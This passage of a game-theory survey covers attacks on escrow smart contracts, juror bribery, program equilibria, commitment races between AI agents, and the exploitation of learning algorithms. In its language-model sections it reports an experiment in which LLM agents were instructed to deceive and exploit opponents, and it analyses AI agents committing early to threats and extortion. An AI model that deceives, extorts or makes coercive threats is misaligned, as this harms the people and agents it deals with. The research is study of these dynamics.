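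The contract is not resilient, even without assuming that the seller is malicious. The attack is one of the seller's best options, so it is an equilibrium of the game with commitments, and the original game has no equilibrium with the same payoffs. Malice matters only for predicting whether a seller would choose the attack. Burning the buyer's deposit is important because if the contract gave it to the seller instead, he would earn 13 from the attack and would choose it for profit alone.

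### How the buyer's own device exposes her

The attack also fails if the buyer cannot commit. She decides whether to dispute the file after the seller has sent it. She could promise to file a false complaint, but she would not keep the promise, because she would get 5 by accepting the file and only 2 by disputing it. The seller knows this, so his demand achieves nothing.

The result therefore stays the same if only the seller can commit. It also stays the same if only the buyer can, because she already gets her best possible payoff. The contract is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient, like the earlier game between the shop and its supplier. Like the supplier, the buyer is vulnerable because she has a device she could use to meet the other side's demand.

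Designers of voting systems protect voters from a similar danger. *Preventing Coercion in E-Voting* describes a system as coercion-resistant if a voter cannot prove to a coercer how she voted, even if she cooperates with him. Threatening her is then much less useful, because the coercer can't check whether she obeyed. A buyer would have the same protection if others could see that she had no way to bind herself.

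The device protects the buyer if she uses it first. She can commit to accepting any correct file and disputing any wrong one, whatever the seller demands through his program. His best response is then to send the correct file.

### A contract that calls an oracle

*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) presents the second contract, which is designed for things that a program cannot check, such as a book or a roof repair. The buyer pays the price into the contract, and the seller delivers the item. If the buyer accepts it, the seller gets the price. If she disputes it, she adds a deposit, and the seller can forfeit or contest the dispute by adding an equal deposit. If he forfeits, she gets back the price and her deposit.

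Only a contested dispute goes to an oracle, here an arbiter who examines the evidence. The winner receives the price *x* and gets their own deposit back, and the loser's deposit pays the arbiter. The deposit is λ, and the arbiter's error rate is γ.

Suppose the price is 10, the item is worth 15 to the buyer and 6 to the seller, each deposit is 10, and the arbiter is wrong one time in ten. The seller first decides whether to send the item. The buyer then accepts or disputes, and the seller responds to any dispute.

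| Item | Buyer | Seller's response | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | Accepts | | 5 | 4 |
| Sent | Disputes | Forfeits | 15 | −6 |
| Sent | Disputes | Contests | −3 | 2 |
| Not sent | Accepts | | −10 | 10 |
| Not sent | Disputes | Forfeits | 0 | 0 |
| Not sent | Disputes | Contests | −2 | −8 |

(Schwartzbach's formula for the third row gives the buyer −16.5, because it counts the value of the item only if she wins the dispute. She has the item either way, so −3 is correct. The conditions below are the same with either figure.)

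An honest seller contests a false dispute, because 2 is better than −6. A seller who sent nothing forfeits, because 0 is better than −8. The buyer therefore accepts the item if it arrives and disputes if it doesn't, and the seller sends it. The payoffs are (5, 4).

For this to work, the arbiter must be right more often than not, and the deposit must satisfy

*x*γ/(1 − γ) < λ < *x*(1 − γ)/γ.

Here the deposit must be between about 1.1 and 90. With a deposit of 1, the buyer would raise a false dispute, because it would cost her 9.9 on average, less than the price of 10 she would otherwise pay. With a deposit of 100, an honest seller would forfeit rather than contest a false dispute, because contesting it would cost him 10 on average in lost deposits and bring in only 9. The range narrows as the arbiter's error rate rises. At 45%, the deposit must be between about 8.2 and 12.2, and at 50% no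 deposit works.

Schwartzbach recommends a deposit equal to the price. In the example, every wrong move in a dispute then costs at least 8, or *x*(1 − 2γ). He presents this as the safety margin of the whole contract, but the seller's decision to send the item has a margin of only 4, the difference between the price and what the item is worth to the seller.

### Why the second contract resists

Suppose the seller commits first. The only outcome he prefers to honest trade is keeping the item while the buyer accepts, which would give him 10 and her −10. To force this, he would need to threaten something worse for her than −10. The worst he can do is send nothing and contest her dispute. She would then lose 20 if the arbiter made a mistake, but this happens one time in ten, so she would lose only 2 on average and would rather dispute than accept.

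The seller could instead demand a false dispute, as in the attack on the first contract. But the arbiter would wrongly side with the buyer one time in ten, and the seller would then lose both the price and his deposit. His payoff would fall from 4 to 2, so even a weakly malicious seller has no reason to make the demand.

Suppose the buyer commits first. The only outcome she prefers to honest trade is keeping the item and getting a full refund, which would leave the seller with a payoff of −6. He can always get at least 0 by not sending the item and forfeiting any dispute, so no threat can make him accept that outcome.

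This argument works for any deposit in the range above. The upper limit now also protects the buyer from a seller who commits to contesting every dispute. With a deposit of 100, a buyer who received nothing would lose 11 on average in a contested dispute, so against such a seller the buyer would do better to accept the loss of 10.

(One line of the proof in Landis and Schwartzbach's paper on side contracts says that the seller picks the outcome in which he sends nothing and contests the dispute. The inequalities just before it show that he picks honest trade, as the theorem requires.)

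### Threat and gain

Landis and Schwartzbach conclude that an attack is worthwhile only if the attacker can carry out a threat and prefers the resulting outcome. They say that the oracle weakens the threat and removes the seller's incentive.

The second effect is more important. The threat is weaker than the garbage threat against the original first contract, which would cost the buyer 20 with a deposit of 10, but stronger than the threat in the simplified version, where refusing left her with 0. For some deposits, it would even produce a false dispute. With a deposit of 8, the buyer would comply because she would get −1.8 on average by refusing and −1.2 by complying. The contract is still resilient because the attack would leave the seller with 2.2 instead of 4. But a seller willing to give up 1.8 to cost the buyer 6.2 could carry it out, because the proof rules out attacks only by sellers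 who act on malice when it costs them nothing.

The proof also covers only the moves written into the contract. Suppose the seller publishes a program that sends the item only if the buyer first pays him an extra 6 through a separate contract, and otherwise sends nothing and contests any dispute. The buyer ends up with −1 if she pays and −2 if she refuses, so she pays 16 in total for an item worth 15. The seller's payoff rises from 4 to 10. Once her money is in escrow, she is vulnerable to such a demand even though the contract is resilient. She could avoid it by refusing to sign, or by committing first to ignore any demand for extra money.

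### Can a physical sale do without the oracle?

Goharshady (2021), in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties*, argues that no smart contract for physical goods can protect the buyer if it involves only her and the seller. He starts with the design used by BitHalo. If the item's price is 10, the buyer deposits 20 and the seller deposits 10. Each then declares whether the item arrived. If they agree that it did, the contract transfers 10 of the buyer's deposit to the seller and returns the rest of the money to whoever deposited it. If they agree that it didn't, both get their deposits back. If they disagree, the contract burns both deposits.

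On a blockchain, one party declares first and can exploit this design by lying. A seller who has sent nothing can declare that the item arrived. The buyer then loses 10 if she agrees and 20 if she tells the truth, so she agrees. A buyer who has received the item can cheat the seller in the same way by declaring first that it never came. The usual argument for the design is that both parties do best to tell the truth if they expect the other to do so, but this doesn't apply when the second party can see that the first has lied.

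Hiding the declarations until both are final doesn't solve the problem, because a cheating seller wants the buyer to know what he has declared. To discourage him from revealing it, the contract could give all the money to whichever party discovers the other's secret code. But he could instead lock 100 in a second contract that returns the money only if his hidden declaration is "delivered". The buyer can then infer what he declared without learning the code.

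Goharshady extends this attack to any two-party escrow contract that meets six conditions, which he considers necessary for a sale. In the attack, the seller locks up more money than he could gain from the escrow, and gets it back only if he sticks to the claim that he delivered. Another deposit goes to the buyer if she can show that he contradicted this claim in the escrow.

The crucial condition is that the buyer loses more than the price whenever the two sides disagree. Without such a penalty, she could keep the item and dispute the delivery at no extra cost. But a contract that can't observe the delivery has to impose the same penalty on an honest buyer who received nothing. An oracle lets the contract treat lying and honest buyers differently. In the example with deposits of 10, a contested dispute costs a lying buyer 18 on average and an honest one only 2.

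Goharshady's result assumes that the seller gets his commitments onto the blockchain first and that the buyer never punishes him at her own expense. If she could commit before him to reporting every failed delivery, he would lose his deposit by cheating. Two parties could therefore trade safely, but the buyer's safety would depend on her committing first.

The theorem does not apply to the first contract because that contract can check a file by its hash. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari suggest extending it to physical goods by selling the digital key to a locked box, but this would again require a third party, to check that the right item was in the box.

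### How reliable is the arbiter?

The second contract's resilience depends on the arbiter's error rate. Schwartzbach suggests that fully anonymous traders, who can't submit evidence that would identify them, could replace the arbiter with a coin toss. With a deposit equal to the price, honesty is still an equilibrium, but the parties no longer do strictly better by being honest in a dispute. A seller who can commit can exploit this. If he sends nothing and is bound to contest any dispute, the buyer loses 10 on average whether she disputes or accepts. Offering her one cent to accept would then make accepting her better option.

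Another option is Kleros, a blockchain service in which jurors earn a reward for voting with the majority and pay a penalty otherwise. Each juror is meant to vote honestly because they expect the others to. Schwartzbach noted in 2020 that nobody had measured how often Kleros was wrong.

The proof treats the error rate as fixed, but jurors are also players, and someone could make commitments to them. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, described such an attack on similar voting schemes in a 2015 essay, *The P + epsilon Attack*. Suppose jurors earn 1 for voting with the majority and 0 otherwise. A dishonest seller commits that, if he loses, he will pay 1.1 to every juror who voted for him. If most of the others vote for the buyer, a juror earns 1.1 by voting for the seller and 1 by voting for the buyer. If most of the others vote for the seller, a juror earns 1 by voting for the seller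 and 0 by voting for the buyer. Every juror therefore does better by voting for the seller, so he wins the dispute and pays no bribes.

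## What happens when AI agents can read one another's programs?

Agents that can read one another's programs before they act can cooperate where they otherwise would not, but many unequal outcomes also become stable. The attacks on auctions and escrow depended on who committed first. Most research on readable programs instead assumes that all players submit their programs at the same time. Each program can then read the others, but the players write theirs without knowing which programs they will face.

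### Programs that recognise their own copy

A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the idea and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, which the third section describes. In the version below, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

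| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else makes the other program defect, and then gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once.

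The programs only compare texts, like the hash checks in the second section, so they can't simulate each other forever. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls equilibria of this kind very brittle. Two players who both want to cooperate will end up defecting if one program contains an extra space, so agents from different companies would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Each player also needs to know that the program it reads is the one that will act, which requires secure hardware or a similar device.

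### Programs that look for a proof

A more robust program considers what its opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof below a certain length and defects otherwise. Since the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

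Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that DupocBot cooperates with its own copy if the limit on proof length is high enough. This result is not obvious, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless series of proofs about proofs.

Their argument relies on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". Anyone who reads the code can prove that if P has a short enough proof, then P is true, because DupocBot would find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem states that whenever a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. (The actual argument uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.) So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

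A program that cooperates by default can do worse than one that defects by default. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the open question of what happens when the two meet, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DupocBot, it defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, so by the same symmetry two copies of CupodBot defect, although each cooperates by default.

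Proof search works only if the opponent's program is simple enough to analyse. No method can analyse every program (see the second section), and a proof may be too long to find even when one exists.

A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever by giving each a small chance, say 5%, of cooperating without running the other's code. Otherwise, the program does whatever its opponent would do against it. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, the program loses only 0.05 on average. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating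 and then copies the opponent's previous move.

### Almost any bargain can be stable

Tennenholtz also proved, much more generally, that players in any finite game can agree on any strategies that give each player at least its threat point, the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. All the players submit the same program, which contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for each player. If one player's program differs from the rest, the others carry out that player's punishment.

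In the U and D game from the first section, the row player's threat point is 2. The column player's is 0.5, because it can guarantee that average by tossing a coin between Left and Right. The row player can therefore earn anything from 2 to 3.5 in a program equilibrium. It earned up to 3.99 when it committed to a rule that responded to the column player's actual move. A program is less powerful than that rule because it can read that its opponent will toss a coin, but not how the coin will land.

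Tennenholtz's construction can't produce outcomes that require the players to coordinate their random choices. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give an example in which two players each decide whether to fight for a prize. A player who fights gets 2 if the other also fights and 10 if the other doesn't, while a player who doesn't fight gets 0. Fighting is always better, so without commitments both fight. They could average 5 each if a shared coin flip decided which one of them fought, but if they randomise separately, the most they can both average is 3.125.

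Programs can solve this with a jointly controlled lottery. Each player picks 0 or 1 at random and writes it into its program. If the numbers match, player 1 fights and player 2 gives way. If they differ, the roles are reversed. Neither player can improve its odds as long as the other picks at random. If either submits a program that doesn't follow the scheme, the other fights, which leaves the deviating player with a payoff of at most 2.

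The commitment folk theorem generalises this example. For any finite two-player game, Kalai and colleagues construct a set of commitment devices that can support any pair of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided the players could jointly achieve that pair and it gives each player at least its threat point. (The name "folk theorem" comes from a similar result for repeated games, which game theorists knew long before anyone published it.) The devices are voluntary, meaning that a player can always choose its action in the original game without committing, and the other player's device can't respond to that choice.

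People can also serve as such devices. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple who can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, each spouse does at least as well by hiring a flexible lawyer as by any other choice, so both can hire one and cooperate.

The theorem depends on what a commitment responds to. If two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each device respond to the other device rather than to the resulting action. In the shops' case, each advertisement would have to specify a price for every advertisement the competitor might publish. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's reaction functions, described in the third section,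 respond to actions, so they can be consistent with several outcomes or with none.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach, and some are very unequal. In the prize game, the players could use a lottery that player 1 wins four times in five. Player 1 would average 8 and player 2 would average 2, no more than it could get by fighting. This is still an equilibrium, because player 2 can't do better by changing only its own program. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the most unequal equilibrium gives one player about 2.67 and the other 0.

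The theorem also doesn't account for the effect on people other than the players. Kalai and colleagues point out that when shops promise to match any competitor's price, each shop may do best to charge the monopoly price. The shops then cooperate at their customers' expense, just as the bidders in the auction attack cooperate at the seller's expense.

Finally, these results assume that players know one another's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* addresses this with devices that reveal a player's private information only if the other player's device meets certain conditions. It proves a folk theorem for such devices, which again shows which outcomes are possible but doesn't predict which one players will choose.

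### When one program comes first

The order of commitment can determine which of these equilibria the players reach. Suppose player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma publishes this program before player 2 submits one: "If the other program always cooperates with me, cooperate 40% of the time. Otherwise, defect." Player 2 averages 0.2 by submitting a program that always cooperates and can get at most 0 with any other. Player 2 therefore always cooperates, and player 1 averages 2.6, compared with 2 under mutual cooperation.

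This demand is risky if both players submit programs at the same time. If player 2 submits DupocBot or the program that cooperates only with its own copy, both players defect and player 1 gets 0. If both players make the demand, both get 0. But DupocBot protects player 2 only if player 2 commits to it regardless of what player 1 has done, because a player who chose its program after reading the demand would prefer 0.2 to 0.

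Submitting programs at the same time doesn't entirely remove the problem, because a player may be able to predict what the other will submit. If player 2 is known to predict accurately and respond as profitably as it can, player 1 can safely make the demand. Player 2 would be better off if it could show that it couldn't predict player 1's program, just as the supplier in the third section would have been better off without a commitment device.

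### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this gives agents a reason to bind themselves as early as possible, perhaps before they have thought carefully. The argument applies to agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent gives in to a believable threat, however outrageous, if it expects resisting to turn out worse, and it threatens anyone it expects to give in. It therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other agents have committed to, because after that its best response may be to give in.

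A threat works only on agents that know about it, so what each agent knows matters here, not when the agents commit. If two agents each commit without knowing what the other has done, their commitments may conflict.

The Effective Altruism Foundation, in its 2019 research agenda on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems, compares such clashes to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose two agents compete for a prize worth 10. Each can commit to carrying out a destructive threat unless it gets the whole prize. If neither commits, they share the prize equally. If only one commits, it gets the whole prize. If both commit, they carry out their threats and each loses 10. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits one time in three. Each gets 3.33 on average, and both carry out their threats one time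 in nine.

The agenda suggests that an agent could commit more carefully, carrying out its threat only if the other agent refuses a particular split. If the split gives both agents more than 3.33, both should prefer it to the original game. But many splits meet this condition, and if one agent insists on 6 and the other on 5, they still carry out their threats. The agenda acknowledges this and suggests committing to a bargaining procedure, such as alternating offers, instead of a fixed split.

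Another reply is that an agent can make unfair demands unprofitable without always refusing them. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide 10 or both get nothing, and one considers 5 fair. If the other demands 6, the first can accept with a probability just below five sixths. The agent demanding 6 then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so it gains nothing over making a fair offer. For a demand of 9, the probability would be just below five ninths. Two agents whose ideas of fairness differ slightly would still reach a deal most of the time.

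This policy limits the damage from a clash, but it doesn't remove the reason to commit early. Once somebody has irrevocably demanded 6, accepting the remaining 4 is better than risking getting nothing. An agent that uses the policy must therefore have bound itself to it before learning of the demand, or be the kind of agent that follows such a policy regardless. It also needs a standard of fairness, which is much easier to find when dividing a sum of money than in most real disputes.

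*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could resist pressure by not learning about other agents until it has made a sensible commitment. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now defends the weaker claim that, if the two sides' demands add up to slightly more than is available, the proposed solution can stop this from leading to disaster.

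A shared rule could also impose a delay before commitments become binding, so that agents can withdraw demands that clash. Someone would have to enforce the delay, and agents might start a new race to make the last change before the deadline.

Kokotajlo's argument is sound for agents that care only about consequences, meet once and can bind themselves completely. In ordinary life, people who give in to one threat often invite more, so a reputation for refusing is valuable. Such a reputation should also protect AI agents that deal with each other repeatedly under lasting identities. It would protect them less in a single encounter with very high stakes, or where an agent can easily open a new account. The argument does not include an estimate of how often real agents would face such conditions.

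### Language models as players

Until recently, researchers could study these games only with human-written programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether language models can understand and write such programs.

In the first test, models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced nearly every meaningful word in the code with random strings. Models did worse on strategies that randomise. Current models are stronger and would probably do better. However, the test covers only one very simple opponent, and a model that could run the code would often not need to predict anything.

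In the next experiment, agents based on Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote programs to play against each other. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, repeated for ten rounds. In the other, players collected coins on a grid and lost two points whenever the opponent took a coin of their colour. Each program received its opponent's code as an input. After every game, the agents saw the result and the opponent's code and wrote new programs. Each pairing played ten such games, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times.

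Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. All three types generally scored highest against the agents told not to deceive, though those agents suffered only moderate exploitation.

In a simulated population where more successful types became more common, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over in the coin game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the non-deceptive or the deceptive agents, depending on how it started.

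The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first game and less over time, while the agents relied more on rewriting their own programs between games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which needs only the history of play. These results show that language models can adapt to code they have read, but provide little evidence about whether reading code makes cooperation possible, because repeated play can sustain cooperation without it.

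In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the other player's code and repeatedly improves its own in response. This method performed well in several coordination games and a food-gathering task, all of which reward players for working together. If the players' interests conflicted more, an agent that always looks for the best response to its opponent's code would be an ideal follower for a player who commits first.

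### Strategies written in English

Agents could also publish their strategies in ordinary language. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, held a tournament between nine short written strategies. In each round, one player, the dictator, either shared 60 units equally or took them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' strategies and decided which choice the dictator's strategy implied. Each strategy played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

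Glass assumed that extra units matter less to a player who already has many. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, so a player who shares five times still gains overall if somebody else shares with them once.

The most successful strategy, Mirror, shares only with recipients that would share with it. It scored 59.1 in total, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. The second-place strategy, which scored 59.0, shares with cooperators but takes from players that are too generous to defectors. Chivalry, third with 57.7, treats each player as that player would treat one that always shares. Although the second- and third-place strategies both reward cooperation, they take from each other, because Chivalry shares with players that always share and the second-place strategy takes from them.

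Two other models judged the same 81 encounters and agreed with the original decisions in 97.5% and 96.3% of cases. The judge still had an important influence. For example, when Mirror meets its own copy, sharing and taking both fit the strategy's text. The original model chose sharing, partly because it associated the strategy with tit for tat. Löb's theorem settles the same kind of question for DupocBot, but for Mirror the answer depends on how the judge reads the author's intentions.

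The result also depends on the assumed payoffs. If players valued every unit equally, sharing would bring no joint gain, and Glass finds that cooperation loses its advantage in that case.

Neither the tournament nor Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment tests extortion by a first mover. Glass fixed all nine strategies together, and none of them offers an opponent a barely acceptable deal backed by a threat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents could try to exploit each other, but both rewrote their programs before every game, so neither could commit to a demand. In a direct test, one agent would bind itself to a program like the 40% demand above and show it to a second agent, and the experimenter would record whether the second agent complies.

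### How much do agents need to know?

Real agents will often know something about one another without having the full code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a signal that lists the programs it might be facing and the probability of each.

Signals about a player's program can provably be worthless. Suppose that each player could always switch to a program that takes any action the player chooses but sends the same signal as before. The opponent then can't reward or punish the change, so the only equilibrium outcomes without randomising are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. Testing an opponent's program on a few sample cases has the same problem if the program can behave differently in the real game.

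Duclaux and colleagues then ran experiments with eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and some that simulate their opponents, using the payoffs in the table above. With full information, the game has equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and full defection. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least one ninth. They also simulated populations in which successful programs spread, and every population ended in full cooperation.

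They next varied how much the signal reveals about the opponent's identity, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). A program cooperates if, given the signal, the opponent is likely enough to be one it would cooperate with under full information. The researchers call this required probability the program's caution.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as the signal improved. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on how programs behave, both players defected in every equilibrium at a signal level of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 for signals based on the text of the programs. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with full information. In a few narrow ranges below the threshold, populations kept cycling between programs.

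These thresholds apply to eight hand-picked programs, and the researchers leave open whether more information always helps in other games. The outcomes of two pairings also depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. If the answer is the opposite of the one assumed here, high levels of information still produce full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

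Better information could help an extortionist as well. The 40% demand works only if player 1 can verify that player 2's program always cooperates. If player 2 could substitute a program that looks the same but defects, it would do so, and player 1 would have no reason to make the demand. But mutual cooperation would fail for the same reason. The eight programs include none that makes an unequal demand, so the experiments can't show how much of the gain from better information would go to whoever commits first. (A later section considers limiting what agents can learn about one another as a design choice.)

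## Can a committed player exploit an agent that learns, and can the agent be built to resist?

A player can lead a learning agent without a contract or readable code by keeping to one strategy until the agent learns to respond to it. Against some common learning methods, the player can earn more than it could with a binding commitment. Other methods prevent this extra gain, but the player keeps the ordinary advantage of leading.

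### Leading by repetition

Suppose two players play the U and D game from the first section thousands of times, choosing simultaneously in each round, and the row player always plays D. The column player gets 0 whenever it tries Left and 1 whenever it tries Right, so it learns to play Right without having to believe any announcement. The row player then earns 3 a round instead of the 2 it would get in the Nash equilibrium. It can average 3.49 by mixing in U 49% of the time, as in the first section.

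The row player resists the short-term gain from switching to U because the learner would move to Left after seeing U too often.

A leader's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn by committing to a fixed strategy, pure or mixed, against a follower who responds optimally. In this game, this value is 3.5.

### Regret and swap regret

How far a leader can push a learner depends on what the learner's method guarantees. The usual guarantee concerns regret, which is the difference between what the best single action would have earned and what the learner did earn. Let *a*ₜ be the leader's action in round *t*, *b*ₜ the learner's action, and *u* the learner's payoff. Then

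regret = the maximum over actions *b* of Σₜ [*u*(*a*ₜ, *b*) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)].

A method is no-regret if its average regret per round approaches zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It considers every rule π that replaces each action with another (or with itself), such as "whenever I played B, play C instead":

swap regret = the maximum over rules π of Σₜ [*u*(*a*ₜ, π(*b*ₜ)) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)].

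| Round | A pays | B pays | C pays | The learner plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | B |

In these four rounds the learner earns 4. Always playing C would also have earned 4, and always playing A or always playing B would have earned only 2, so the learner's regret is 0. But if it had played C whenever it played B, it would have earned 6, so its swap regret is 2.

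A learner that always plays the action with the best record can have high regret, because an opponent that predicts its choice can hold its payoff to zero every round. No-regret methods therefore randomise. Exponential Weights, one of the most popular, gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its past payoffs and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that, with suitable tuning, its average regret after *n* rounds with *k* actions is at most 2√(ln *k*/*n*) times the range of payoffs. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 2% of the range.

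Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a leader who knows the learner's payoffs can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, if the game is long enough. They assume that the learner has no action it could always replace without loss. In the U and D game, when the leader plays U 49% of the time, the learner gets 0.51 on average from Right and 0.49 from Left, so each round of Left adds 0.02 to the learner's regret. If its total regret after 10,000 rounds is 20, it has played Left at most about 1,000 times.

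A leader may do better by staying further from the tipping point. If it plays U only 40% of the time, each round of Left adds 0.2 to the learner's regret, so the same total regret allows only about 100 such rounds. In the worst case, the leader averages 3.38 with this strategy, compared with 3.29 when playing closer to the tipping point.

### Training a learner and then exploiting it

Exponential Weights is what Deng and colleagues call a mean-based method. A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is clearly lower than another's. Deng and colleagues give a game in which a leader can exploit any such learner. The version below replaces a very small number in their table with 0.1. The leader picks the row, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

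| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom against Right, which gives it 2. But a follower who knows the leader favours Bottom prefers Middle, which gives the leader −2. Right is a best response only if the leader plays Top at least half the time, and the leader then averages 0 or less. Left always gives the leader 0, so the leader's Stackelberg value is 0.

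Now suppose the leader plays Top for 50 rounds and Bottom for the next 50, while the learner plays whichever action has the best record. The last column gives what each action would have earned the learner from the start. (The learner starts with Left and leaves it as soon as Right draws level.)

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader's payoff per round | Totals for Left, Middle and Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
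| 1–50 | Top | Left | 0 | 5, −50, 0 |
| 51–55 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −45, 0 |
| 56–100 | Bottom | Right | 2 | −45, 0, 0 |

The leader earns 90 in total, or 0.9 a round. Middle is the learner's best action in every round from the 51st onwards, but the leader's 50 rounds of Top give Middle such a bad record that the record takes the rest of the game to recover.

The learner earns 0, and no single action would have earned more, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is 45, because it could have earned 1 in each of the last 45 rounds by playing Middle instead of Right.

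Exponential Weights changes its probabilities gradually, so the leader needs a much longer game to gain this much. With the tuning above, the same two-phase plan would earn the leader about 0.6 a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.8 over 100,000.

The same weakness exists in repeated auctions. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes earlier work in which a seller who faces a bidder with such an algorithm can vary the auction over time to take everything the bidder would have gained.

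*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) lists as an open problem whether a leader can efficiently compute its best plan against a mean-based learner. Even if it cannot, a simple plan can be very profitable, as the example shows.

This kind of exploitation is impossible in some games. Deng and colleagues prove that no leader can beat its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, or if the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the only swap rules are "always play A", "always play B" and "exchange A and B". The gain from the exchange is the sum of the gains from the other two, so a learner with no regret also has no swap regret. The leader in the U and D game therefore cannot average more than 3.5 in the long run.

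### What a no-swap-regret learner prevents

Deng and colleagues also prove that, in any game, no leader can average more than its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner. In the rounds when the learner played Right, the leader played some mixture of its actions. If Right was not close to a best response to that mixture, the learner could have gained by switching to another action in those rounds, so it would have swap regret. Right must therefore have been close to a best response, which means the leader averaged about what it could have earned by committing to the mixture, and that is at most its Stackelberg value. The same is true for the rounds when the learner played Left or Middle.

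A standard construction builds such a learner from ordinary no-regret algorithms. It runs a separate copy for each action, and each copy learns mainly from the rounds in which the learner plays that copy's action. In the game above, the copy for Right has almost no history when the learner first moves to Right. Because the leader is now playing Bottom, Middle has a higher payoff than Right, and the copy switches to Middle almost at once. A leader who continued the plan would then lose 2 a round.

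This protection caps the leader at its Stackelberg value but does not restore the equilibrium that the players would reach without commitment. In the U and D game, the leader can still get 3.49 against a no-swap-regret learner, and the learner gets about half of its Nash equilibrium payoff. The game is not Stackelberg resilient, and a better learning method does not change that.

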